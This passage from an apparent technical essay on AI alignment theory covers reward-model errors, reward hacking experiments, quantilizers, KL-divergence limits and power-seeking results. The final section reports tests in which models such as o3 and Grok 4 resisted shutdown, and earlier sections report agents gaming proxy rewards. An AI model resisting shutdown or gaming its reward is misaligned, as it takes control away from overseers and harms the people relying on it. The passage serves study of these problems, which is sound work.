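Cross and colleagues say their theorems show only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They call the spiked function unnatural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each function that training might produce. They consider a prior that favours simple functions, but its probabilities depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and changing the language can make the probability of a catastrophe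 arbitrarily high or low.

They also accept that a uniform bound would exclude the worst cases. If f and g differ by at most 0.05 everywhere and f reaches 1, the 2ε argument shows that human value stays at 0.9 or above in the limit. But they doubt developers could guarantee such a bound, because changing g in one tiny region can completely alter its largest error.

### The role of data coverage

Whether a low average error protects people depends on which situations the data cover. Suppose each option makes up at least a share q of the data. If the average error is ε, the errors on any two options add up to at most ε/q, so an agent that maximizes the learned objective has regret of at most ε/q. For any fixed shares, then, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed ε above zero, some shares allow a total loss, because the learned objective can be wrong by a full unit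 about an option whose share is ε or less.

For language models, q is effectively zero. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ 100-token answers, so some answers must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less.

A more useful bound covers only the answers the optimized model gives. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove such a bound for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's judgments and then train a language model to score highly on it.

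Let w be the number of times likelier an answer is under the optimized model than in the reward model's training data. The average error on the optimized model's answers equals the average of w times the error over the training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, then gives

average error after optimization ≤ C × σ,

where σ is the root-mean-square error on the training data and C, the coverage coefficient, is the square root of the average of w².

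If the optimized model gives only answers that made up 1% of the data, in the same proportions as before, C is 10. If those answers made up one part in a million, C is 1,000. In the second case, an error of 0.01 on the training data allows an error of up to 10 on the model's answers, which is no limit for rewards between 0 and 1. C also depends on how the prompts change. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in answers.

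More optimization usually raises C. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) calls the error "decision-dependent" because optimization changes which answers the reward model scores.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports experiments in which agents optimized proxy rewards that had tracked the true reward under ordinary behaviour. One agent controlled a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic. Its proxy was average speed, which goes with shorter commutes among human drivers. The trained agent parked its cars on the motorway's entrance ramps, which let motorway traffic go faster but left everyone behind the parked cars stuck. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. It also fell below its starting level in the other four environments, which included a language model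 and a simulated patient with diabetes.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so a definition of reward hacking that assumes a uniform bound on the error does not fit these cases.

Regularization penalizes the agent for departing from the behaviour that produced the data, which limits C but leaves the reward model's errors in place. Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much the proxy must improve before the true reward is guaranteed to improve too. If the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9 and C, measured over the states and actions the agent visits, is 10, the guarantee requires the proxy to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations. With the type of penalty they recommend, at its best strength, the true reward rose above its starting level in all five environments.

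### Rare states and finite samples

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to find the large errors because they are rare. Developers need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event even once.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of this for people and AI systems that try to reach agreement by sampling from one another's beliefs. Two sets of beliefs can differ by a small amount ν that takes on the order of 1/ν samples to detect. In the worst case, ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, D, so the number of samples grows like e^D. For 50 states, e^D is about 5 × 10²¹.

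Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable across large state spaces as a whole. The proposition is weaker, because it shows that some tasks need that many samples but doesn't show that an optimizer will find the states that sampling missed. Nayebi's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the stronger claim, is to concentrate oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, for example through adversarial sampling. This requires developers to know roughly where those parts are.

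*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies where to collect expert labels when an AI judge supplies the reward. It models training as a Boltzmann optimizer with optimizing power β. Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are bad and truly worth −1, but the judge scores them +1. The judge correctly scores all other outputs 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.004, but at β = 10 training raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 96%.

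The proposed remedy is to label outputs drawn from a different distribution, called the envelope. It samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that training could give it under any reward function reasonably close to the judge's. In a toy model with K different bad outputs and a correction rule that fixes only outputs that experts have labelled, the envelope needs about K log K labels, and no other way of sampling does substantially better. Sampling the original model's ordinary outputs takes about 1/ε times as many labels, where ε is the share of those outputs that are bad.

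One test used trivia questions where the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing for the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the optimized model was wrong more than 33% of the time, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope samples.

In a second experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and the judge rewarded complete ones. Notes with three or more invented vital signs made up 1.6% of the original model's output. Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the model against the revised judge. That share rose to 19.8% when the eight examples were ordinary notes and fell to 1.0% when they were envelope notes. A stronger language model supplied the labels in place of physicians, so the experiment would not reveal any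 errors that model shares with the judge.

The theory behind the envelope also assumes a limit on how much the judge's error can vary from one output to another. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this assumption. The limit can be much larger than the error a safety bound tolerates, but it is still a kind of uniform bound that doesn't come from the data.

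### What happens to bounds that assume a uniform error

For regret ε_ctrl, uniform model error ε_model and margin Δ, the margin bound limits the probability p of an unsafe choice to (ε_ctrl + 2ε_model)/Δ. If developers know only the root-mean-square error σ on their data, the bound becomes

p ≤ (ε_ctrl + 2Cσ)/Δ,

where C is the larger of the coverage coefficients of the agent's policy and the repaired policy, which makes only safe choices. With ε_ctrl = 0.01, σ = 0.02 and Δ = 1, the bound is 5% if C is 1 and 41% if C is 10. Once C passes about 25, the bound allows the agent to choose unsafely every time. The agent reaches that point if it always acts in ways that made up 0.16% of the data.

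Nayebi's theorem on corrigibility needs the same change. In the earlier example, the theorem guaranteed failure below 1% if the uniform model error was at most 0.0036. If C is 25 for each policy that the proof compares, the root-mean-square error has to be at most about 0.00014 for the same guarantee. Errors in a world model cause the same problem, because developers measure them on the situations in their data and the agent may reach situations outside that data.

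Developers also can't calculate C in advance, because it depends on the policy that optimization will produce. They can estimate it afterwards, but further training or a more capable agent would change it. Low test error on the original data therefore doesn't establish the condition these theorems assume, however large the test set is.

### Are real learners too smooth or too simple for this?

One reply is that neural networks don't learn functions with thin spikes, because they tend to learn smooth or simple ones. Smoothness does help in principle. Suppose the error changes by at most L when no dial moves by more than 1, and in proportion for smaller moves. If the error is h at one setting, it is at least h/2 wherever every dial is within h/(2L) of that setting. With n dials, this region fills at least (h/(2L))ⁿ of the space, so the average error must be at least

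(h/2) × (h/(2L))ⁿ.

A small enough average error therefore limits the largest error, which makes the guarantee approximation-robust again. But the average error must be far smaller when there are many dials. With L = 1, ruling out an error of 0.02 requires an average error below 0.0001 for one dial and below 10⁻⁴² for 20 dials.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, studied the same problem for a standard type of neural network. They calculated how many training samples any algorithm needs to guarantee a given uniform accuracy for every function such networks can represent. Their result concerns the whole class, so a particular objective could be easier to learn. The smoothness argument would also be much stronger if the error varied along only a few directions, because n would then be small.

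Simplicity gives less protection than it seems to, because a simple objective can be badly wrong. Average speed is a simple measure of traffic flow, but optimising it led to blocked ramps. The judge of clinical notes followed a simple rule that rewarded recorded vital signs. Both proxies were reasonable rules with no strange spikes, but they stopped working once an agent went beyond ordinary behaviour. A bias towards simple functions might make such errors more likely if the true objective has exceptions that a simpler rule leaves out.

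Some measurements support the reply. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined how often two open reward models gave extreme scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, then used an adversarial search to look for very high scores. Most results were consistent with light tails, meaning extreme scores become rare at least exponentially fast. The search found no enormous scores, and the sequences it found were extremely unlikely to come from an ordinary language model.

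However, Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards, not the errors in them. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and rewards from other sources may behave differently. A reward model that never gives an extreme score can also rank a harmful answer first. In the trivia experiment, the judge's modest preference for agreement was enough to cause this kind of error.

A direct test would measure the error on the outputs that optimization produces. Researchers could train several reward models with progressively smaller errors on ordinary data, optimize a language model against each at several strengths, and have experts label the results. If the reply is right, the largest overestimate should shrink at a steady rate as the ordinary error shrinks, even under stronger optimization. The researchers would also need to test rare, high-stakes situations separately, because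 an average over all outputs could hide failures there. A good result would apply only up to the strength of optimization they tested, because a more capable agent might find an error that they had missed.

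## Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

Designers can limit how hard the agent searches for actions that a learned objective rates highly, instead of trying to remove the objective's errors. The usual method keeps the agent close to a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution. Suppose the delivery robot's base distribution is the routes that human couriers take, and q is 0.01. The robot ranks the routes by its utility function and keeps the top-ranked routes that together make up 1% of the couriers' trips. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often couriers take it. With q = 1, it would imitate the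 couriers. As q approaches zero, it would always take the best-ranked route that any courier ever takes.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its nonnegative cost. The proof of the bound has two steps.

1. The actions in the top fraction had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so none of their probabilities grows by more than a factor of 1/q. All other actions get zero. Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

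2. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)·c(a). By step 1, this is at most the sum of D(a)·c(a) divided by q, which is the base distribution's expected cost divided by q.

If one courier trip in 10,000 causes an accident with a cost of 1, the base cost is 0.0001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. It reaches this limit only if all the dangerous routes rank in the top 1%.

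### What the proof needs

The utility function affects only which actions the quantilizer keeps. The bound therefore holds for any objective, even one that an adversary wrote, and even if the robot ranks the routes inaccurately. The bound also doesn't require a margin between safe and unsafe actions. A better objective makes the robot more useful but doesn't change the bound.

The robot does have to randomize properly, but the guarantee is approximation-robust to errors in its randomization. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. If the robot's distribution is within δ of the quantilizer's by this measure and costs are at most 1, its expected cost rises by at most δ.

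An easy substitute is to draw N actions from the base distribution and take the best. The agent can choose an action a only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N·D(a). Taking the best of 100 draws therefore has the same cost bound as q = 0.01.

No method gets more utility than a quantilizer for the same guarantee. Carey (2019) restates Taylor's argument for this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The worst cost function puts all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, as a multiple of how often people take it, and for any limit on that multiple, a quantilizer gains the most utility. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and similarity to people may have a far worse guarantee, because it can settle on one action. If people take that action once in a billion times, the agent's expected cost can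 be a billion times theirs.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that costs are never negative. If the couriers' habits also have benefits that the utility function leaves out, worth up to 1 unit, these could offset frequent accidents in the couriers' average cost, and the quantilizer might cause the accidents without providing the benefits. Carey's version of the bound covers this case, but for q = 0.01 the limit on the hidden loss rises from 0.01 to about 99. If the hidden benefits and losses both have no limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

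Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. They earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a task where a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the theorem applied.

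### What the base distribution counts

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents that observe a false reward in some states. Suppose that 0.1% of states are corrupt, that the agent can stay in any state, and that at least 3.2% of states give a reward of 0.968 or more out of 1. An agent that picks at random among the states that appear to give this much has at most a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt one, and its regret per step is at most about 0.06. This bound shrinks with the square root of the share of states that are corrupt, so lowering the bound to 0.01 requires that only about one state in 40,000 be corrupt.

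Picking at random among highly rated policies might not help. If thousands of policies collect their reward from the same corrupt state, they may make up most of the top fraction. Designers therefore need a base distribution in which the bad outcome is rare, no matter how many policies lead to it.

The paper also tested quantilizers on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An ordinary learning agent earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step. Quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 when the grid had four good tiles, worth 0.9 each, and between 0.05 and 0.38 when it had only one.

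### When the base distribution is learned

Developers rarely have the true base distribution, so they train a model to imitate people. Let d be the total variation distance between the model and the people, and suppose costs are at most 1. Switching from one distribution to the other changes the expected cost by at most d, so the quantilizer's bound becomes

(base cost + d)/q.

With q = 0.01, a base cost of 0.0001 and d = 0.001, the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.11. For example, suppose no courier ever drives through a crowded market, but the learned model gives this a probability of 0.1%. If the robot's utility function ranks driving through the market first, the quantilizer does it 10% of the time.

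For a fixed q, the guarantee is still approximation-robust, with a constant of 1/q. But it gives no protection once q is as small as d, because the top fraction may then consist entirely of the model's mistakes. In this example, d must be at most 0.0001 to keep the bound at 0.02. So a quantilizer can tolerate any error in its objective, but only very small errors in its model of people.

### Limits on KL divergence

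Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty compares the model in training with the model that training started from. The divergence is the average of ln(P/Q), in nats, over outputs drawn from the model in training, where P is the probability that this model gives to an output and Q is the probability under the starting model.

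A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats is much less restricted than the quantilizer, because KL divergence is an average and can stay low while one rare behaviour becomes far more likely. The table gives the highest probability each method allows for a behaviour, calculated from the definitions.

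| Probability under the base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 18% |

Lowering a behaviour's probability in the base distribution from one in a million to one in a trillion only halves the maximum probability the KL limit allows it. But if the base distribution gives a behaviour zero probability, the limit keeps it at zero.

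*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on total variation distance would be worse. An agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal by its own objective, even if the base distribution perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for unsafe behaviour

A learned imitator almost never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

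Cohen and colleagues prove that collecting more data can't close the gap alone. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian. It starts with every computer program that could be generating the person's actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the actions best.

1. Take any program that imitates the person, and write a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before. After the event, the twin maximizes the agent's reward.

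2. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which describe the event, the reward function and a search for good plans. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

3. The event has never happened, so both programs have made the same predictions. No amount of past data has changed the ratio of their weights.

4. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-maximizing behaviour at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its belief. The agent can then follow that behaviour for the rest of its life at a total KL divergence of at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

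If Δ were 20 bits, 14 nats would be enough. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.) More data helps only because Δ grows as simple events stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

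The result is dangerous only if very high reward is a bad sign, for example because the agent can get it by taking control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent. Their imitator is very different from any real network, so they tested parts of the argument on a language model.

### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base distribution was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, and its architecture prevented it from exceeding that budget.

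The agents learned to say nothing. A silent student gets a neutral reply, which scores 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. Silence was unlikely at first, so the first few empty turns used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so further empty turns used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

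With a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something to which the imitator assigns a probability of only 1 in 22,000 per conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer, but did not measure, that the agent was further from people than from the imitator. When they made the conversations longer under the same budget, empty turns became no less common, even though the KL divergence per token fell. They therefore advise developers to limit the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

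GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred Mixtral's original conversations to the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents' in 89%. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether the best ways to get reward are generally simple. The agents were also rude rather than dangerous.

### The pessimistic imitator

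Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three hypotheses remain:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
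| Hypothesis 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 80%, and it asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. It never takes action C, because two of the hypotheses rule it out.

If the set of hypotheses includes the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the person. Designers can make the chance of ever dropping the true description as small as they like by keeping more hypotheses.

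Keeping more hypotheses means more disagreement and more requests for help. The probability of asking falls to zero over time, because the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite, but the agent can still ask many times. For example, if the probability fell like 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of steps so far, the sum of cubes would be finite and the agent would make about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

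The method also limits how far the agent can improve on people, and nobody knows how to run it at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. If every model in the ensemble gives one chance in a million to something the person would never do, the agent can again do it 38% of the time under a KL limit of 4.6 nats. The theorem also assumes that the true description is among the hypotheses from the start, which Demski and Garrabrant doubt for any agent smaller than its world.

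### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A KL limit can fail even with a perfect base distribution if rewards under that distribution are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than at any exponential rate. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average reward above the target.

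The policy behaves normally except that, with probability c/t, it gets an extreme reward above some level t. This adds at least about c to its average reward. Suppose c is 10 and the base distribution produces rewards above t with probability 1/t².

- At t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of an extreme reward from one in a million to 1%, which uses 0.08 nats.
- At t = 1,000,000, the policy raises it from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, which uses only 0.00015 nats.

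This doesn't work with light tails. If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats no matter how large t was.

If true utility has light tails, a policy this close to the base distribution has almost the same average utility as the base model, and its extreme rewards come from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A KL limit is therefore a knife-edge guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, because any limit above zero allows errors of any size.

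The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence, and that utility might rise too. They are less hopeful about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. Their adversarial search of one reward model found nothing that a policy could exploit in this way. Producing the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

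Designers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

Light tails are not enough to make strong optimization beneficial. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are independent. Suppose utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is exact except for outputs within 1 of the average, where it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then go mostly to ordinary outputs with lucky errors. However high the agent sets its threshold, the average utility of what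 it accepts levels off at 1. (The paper gives 0, but a high threshold favours the best of the ordinary outputs.)

Heavy tails can make quantilizers useless too. Accepting only outputs with a reward above a threshold is the same as quantilizing, and a higher threshold means a smaller q. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of utility and have sufficiently heavier tails than utility does, average utility falls back to the base distribution's level as the threshold rises. Beyond some point, a smaller q therefore loosens the limit on harm and makes the agent less useful.

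### Useful actions may be as rare as harmful ones

A quantilizer can do only what its base distribution might do. Suppose people would write down a workable cure for some cancer once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 100 million. To make success likely, designers would have to set q to about one in ten billion. The cost bound then protects people only if plans with hidden disasters are much rarer than that in the base distribution. In general, a quantilizer can safely do something difficult only if people would do it by chance far more often than they would cause a disaster that its utility function ranks just as highly.

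Such a small q is also hard to implement, because drawing and ranking ten billion plans may be impractical. In that case, developers would have to train a network to produce the top fraction directly, and the network might not give those plans the right probabilities. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Repeated choices

The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, so it compounds when the agent makes many choices. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and people take each step one time in ten for innocent reasons. They would complete the whole plan by chance once in ten billion times, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step can complete it every time. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

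The agent could instead choose a whole plan at once, so that 1/q applies only once, but it would then be much less useful. With q = 0.01, a plan covering 1,000 coin-flip decisions could reliably improve only six of them, because the chance of getting seven right at random is less than one in 100. The imitator's errors also add up over a long plan. An error of one in a million per decision can grow to 0.001 over 1,000 decisions, which is the value of d in the earlier example.

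### Quantilizers that build other agents

A quantilizer may find that it can score highest by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that if the base distribution gives delegation to a maximizer a very low probability, the quantilizer will probably avoid it. This argument works as long as people would almost never delegate that way. But if one human design decision in 1,000 would remove the limit on a successor's optimization, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may remove it 10% of the time.

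A quantilizer has no reason of its own to keep its limit, whereas a perfectly rational maximizer has a reason to keep its utility function. A successor with a smaller q usually scores higher on the quantilizer's utility function, so designs with weaker limits tend to rank in the top fraction. The original cost bound still includes the harm such a successor does, but only if the base cost counts everything that would follow from a human engineer removing the limit.

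## What carries over to trained neural networks

The margin bound and the quantilizer's cost bound both describe agents that choose by a known rule. Nobody writes such a rule for a neural network. Developers train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to its adjustable numbers to improve its score on examples. This produces a policy, but developers can't tell from the procedure which utility function, if any, the policy comes close to maximizing.

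### What epsilon could measure in a network

Every policy is exactly optimal for some utility function. If the delivery robot covers its switch only on Tuesdays, it has zero regret under a function that awards 1 unit for covering the switch on Tuesdays and 1 unit for leaving it exposed on any other day. Calling a network epsilon-optimal therefore means little unless the utility function is specified. The safety theorems assume particular utility functions, such as Nayebi's weighted sum of five terms.

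A network can also be far from optimal for utility functions that ignore phrasing. Suppose it picks plan A under one description of a situation and plan B under another, equally common one. If the plans differ in utility by Δ, the network loses Δ/2 on average, whichever plan is better. It is therefore close to optimal only for utility functions that rate the two plans almost equally.

Developers can sometimes put an upper bound on a network's regret, measured by the training score. If no answer can score above 1 and a network averages 0.97 on a large test, its regret on situations of that kind is at most about 0.03. For most long tasks, though, nobody knows the best possible score. Finding a policy that scores 0.3 higher than the network proves only that the regret is at least 0.3.

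### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that choosing a network's reward doesn't necessarily determine which function the network maximizes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) summarizes his argument that reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

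Suppose staff reward the delivery robot by pressing a button whenever it delivers a parcel. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the delivery, such as recognizing an address and heading for it. A robot that values delivered parcels and one that values button presses behave identically until the robot can press the button itself. If that never happened in training, the staff can't tell from the reward record which robot they have made.

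If Turner is right, adding a term to the reward doesn't add it to the agent's goal. If designers put the compensating term from utility indifference into a reward function, the network would learn some habit that scored well in training. The proof that shutdown makes no difference to the agent's expected utility wouldn't cover that habit.

One reply is that training selects for high reward, so enough training should produce a policy that seeks reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward, including delivered parcels. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success without making it most people's main goal.

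The argument is weaker for systems that plan. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches for moves that score highly on its learned estimate of the outcome, so that estimate functions as a goal. Turner's original argument was about policy-gradient training without such a search. Language models also complicate the argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward, and Turner now considers this more likely than he did in 2022.

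Models often pass flawed tests without doing the intended task. This behaviour could come from a goal of getting reward, but it could also come from a goal of passing tests or pleasing the user, so it doesn't show that a model maximizes reward. Researchers therefore have to find out for each network whether a theorem about reward maximizers describes it.

### When the theorem itself applies

A result about an ideal agent can be useful for a real network in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. The theorem may apply as it stands, its mechanism may serve as a training target, or designers may use the obstacle it describes to predict what will go wrong.

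Someone must check that the theorem's conditions hold for the actual system before applying it. The conditions are easiest to check when they concern ordinary code around the network, such as a program that draws 100 answers and returns the one that a reward model rates highest. The quantilizer's bound applies to this program whatever the network's goals are. If each draw has a one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, the returned answer has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful.

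Developers still need to establish the rate of one in 100,000. They could do so with 95% confidence if none of about 300,000 independent draws were harmful, provided reviewers can recognize harm and the prompts resemble those in use. The bound also covers only one choice at a time.

The margin bound is much harder to apply, because nobody knows how to bound a large network's regret or uniformly bound its model error.

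### Using the mechanism as a training target

Developers can also try to train a network to have the property that made the ideal agent safe, then test whether it does. The proof gives a reason to aim for that property but no longer guarantees the result.

MIRI argues in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that a precise target helps even when developers use gradient descent. It gives the analogy of teaching a network to add. Someone who understands addition can choose good training examples and check whether the network has learned addition in general, while someone who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 will struggle to do either.

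Tests should cover the theorem's conclusion as well as the property the model was trained to have. The models trained with DReST, for example, chose trajectory lengths quite randomly but still often gave up part of their score to influence shutdown. A test of randomness alone would have missed this. Researchers also need to compare against a model with ordinary training, and to test on unfamiliar tasks and at higher stakes than those in training. Christiano's basin-of-attraction argument would need tests over several generations of models.

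### Using the obstacle as a warning

Designers need less evidence to act on a warning than to rely on a guarantee, because it is reasonable to take precautions against a failure that is only 20% likely. But they still need some reason to think that the trained system resembles the agent in the theorem, and that the obstacle remains when the resemblance is only approximate.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a result about power-seeking that doesn't require optimal agents. In their main example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping the value of death with that of either the cherry or the apple makes survival best. Each function that favours death therefore has two variants that favour survival.

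The same counting works for a noisy agent. Suppose Pac-Man chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^utility, and the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 in some order. He dies with probability 67% when death has utility 2, 24% when it has utility 1 and 9% when it has utility 0. Survival is therefore more likely than death in four of the six orders. If the utilities are ten times smaller, the choice is nearly random and survival is more likely in all six.

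Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings in this way can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A procedure that picks death whatever its settings is not retargetable. If each setting that favours the smaller set has n distinct variants that favour the larger one, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli think more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since developers want to direct them to many different tasks.

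The theorem counts settings but doesn't measure how likely training is to produce each one. Thorstad criticizes a related result on these grounds. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the training situations. They described a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to states it can keep revisiting. For a patient agent, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states turns a function that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. Adding enough such states makes the share of functions that favour shutdown arbitrarily small.

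Thorstad objects that networks apply what they learn to similar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake, even though it has never encountered one. Likewise, a model that has learned to comply with shutdown requests may comply with a new one. This objection weakens the estimate of how often agents will resist shutdown, but it doesn't establish that training will produce the right behaviour.

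Results that identify obstacles to safety can also depend on exact optimization. Thornley's first theorem implies that the slightest preference about shutdown makes an agent reliably interfere with the button. Suppose instead that an agent chooses the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in their value. If the difference is 0.01, it chooses the better option only 50.25% of the time. This agent is still unsafe because it interferes about half the time, but how often it interferes now depends on the strength of its preference.

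### Shutdown tests on current models

In the maths-problem tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually resisted shutdown unless told to comply. Thorstad reports how often they resisted under successively stronger instructions:

| Instruction | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
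| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad's figures for the last two instructions cover only Grok 4. A Palisade researcher, commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, says that resistance increased when the team moved the instruction from the user's prompt to the developer's. Harder maths problems made almost no difference.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action triggered the shutdown.

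| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come, with an order to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

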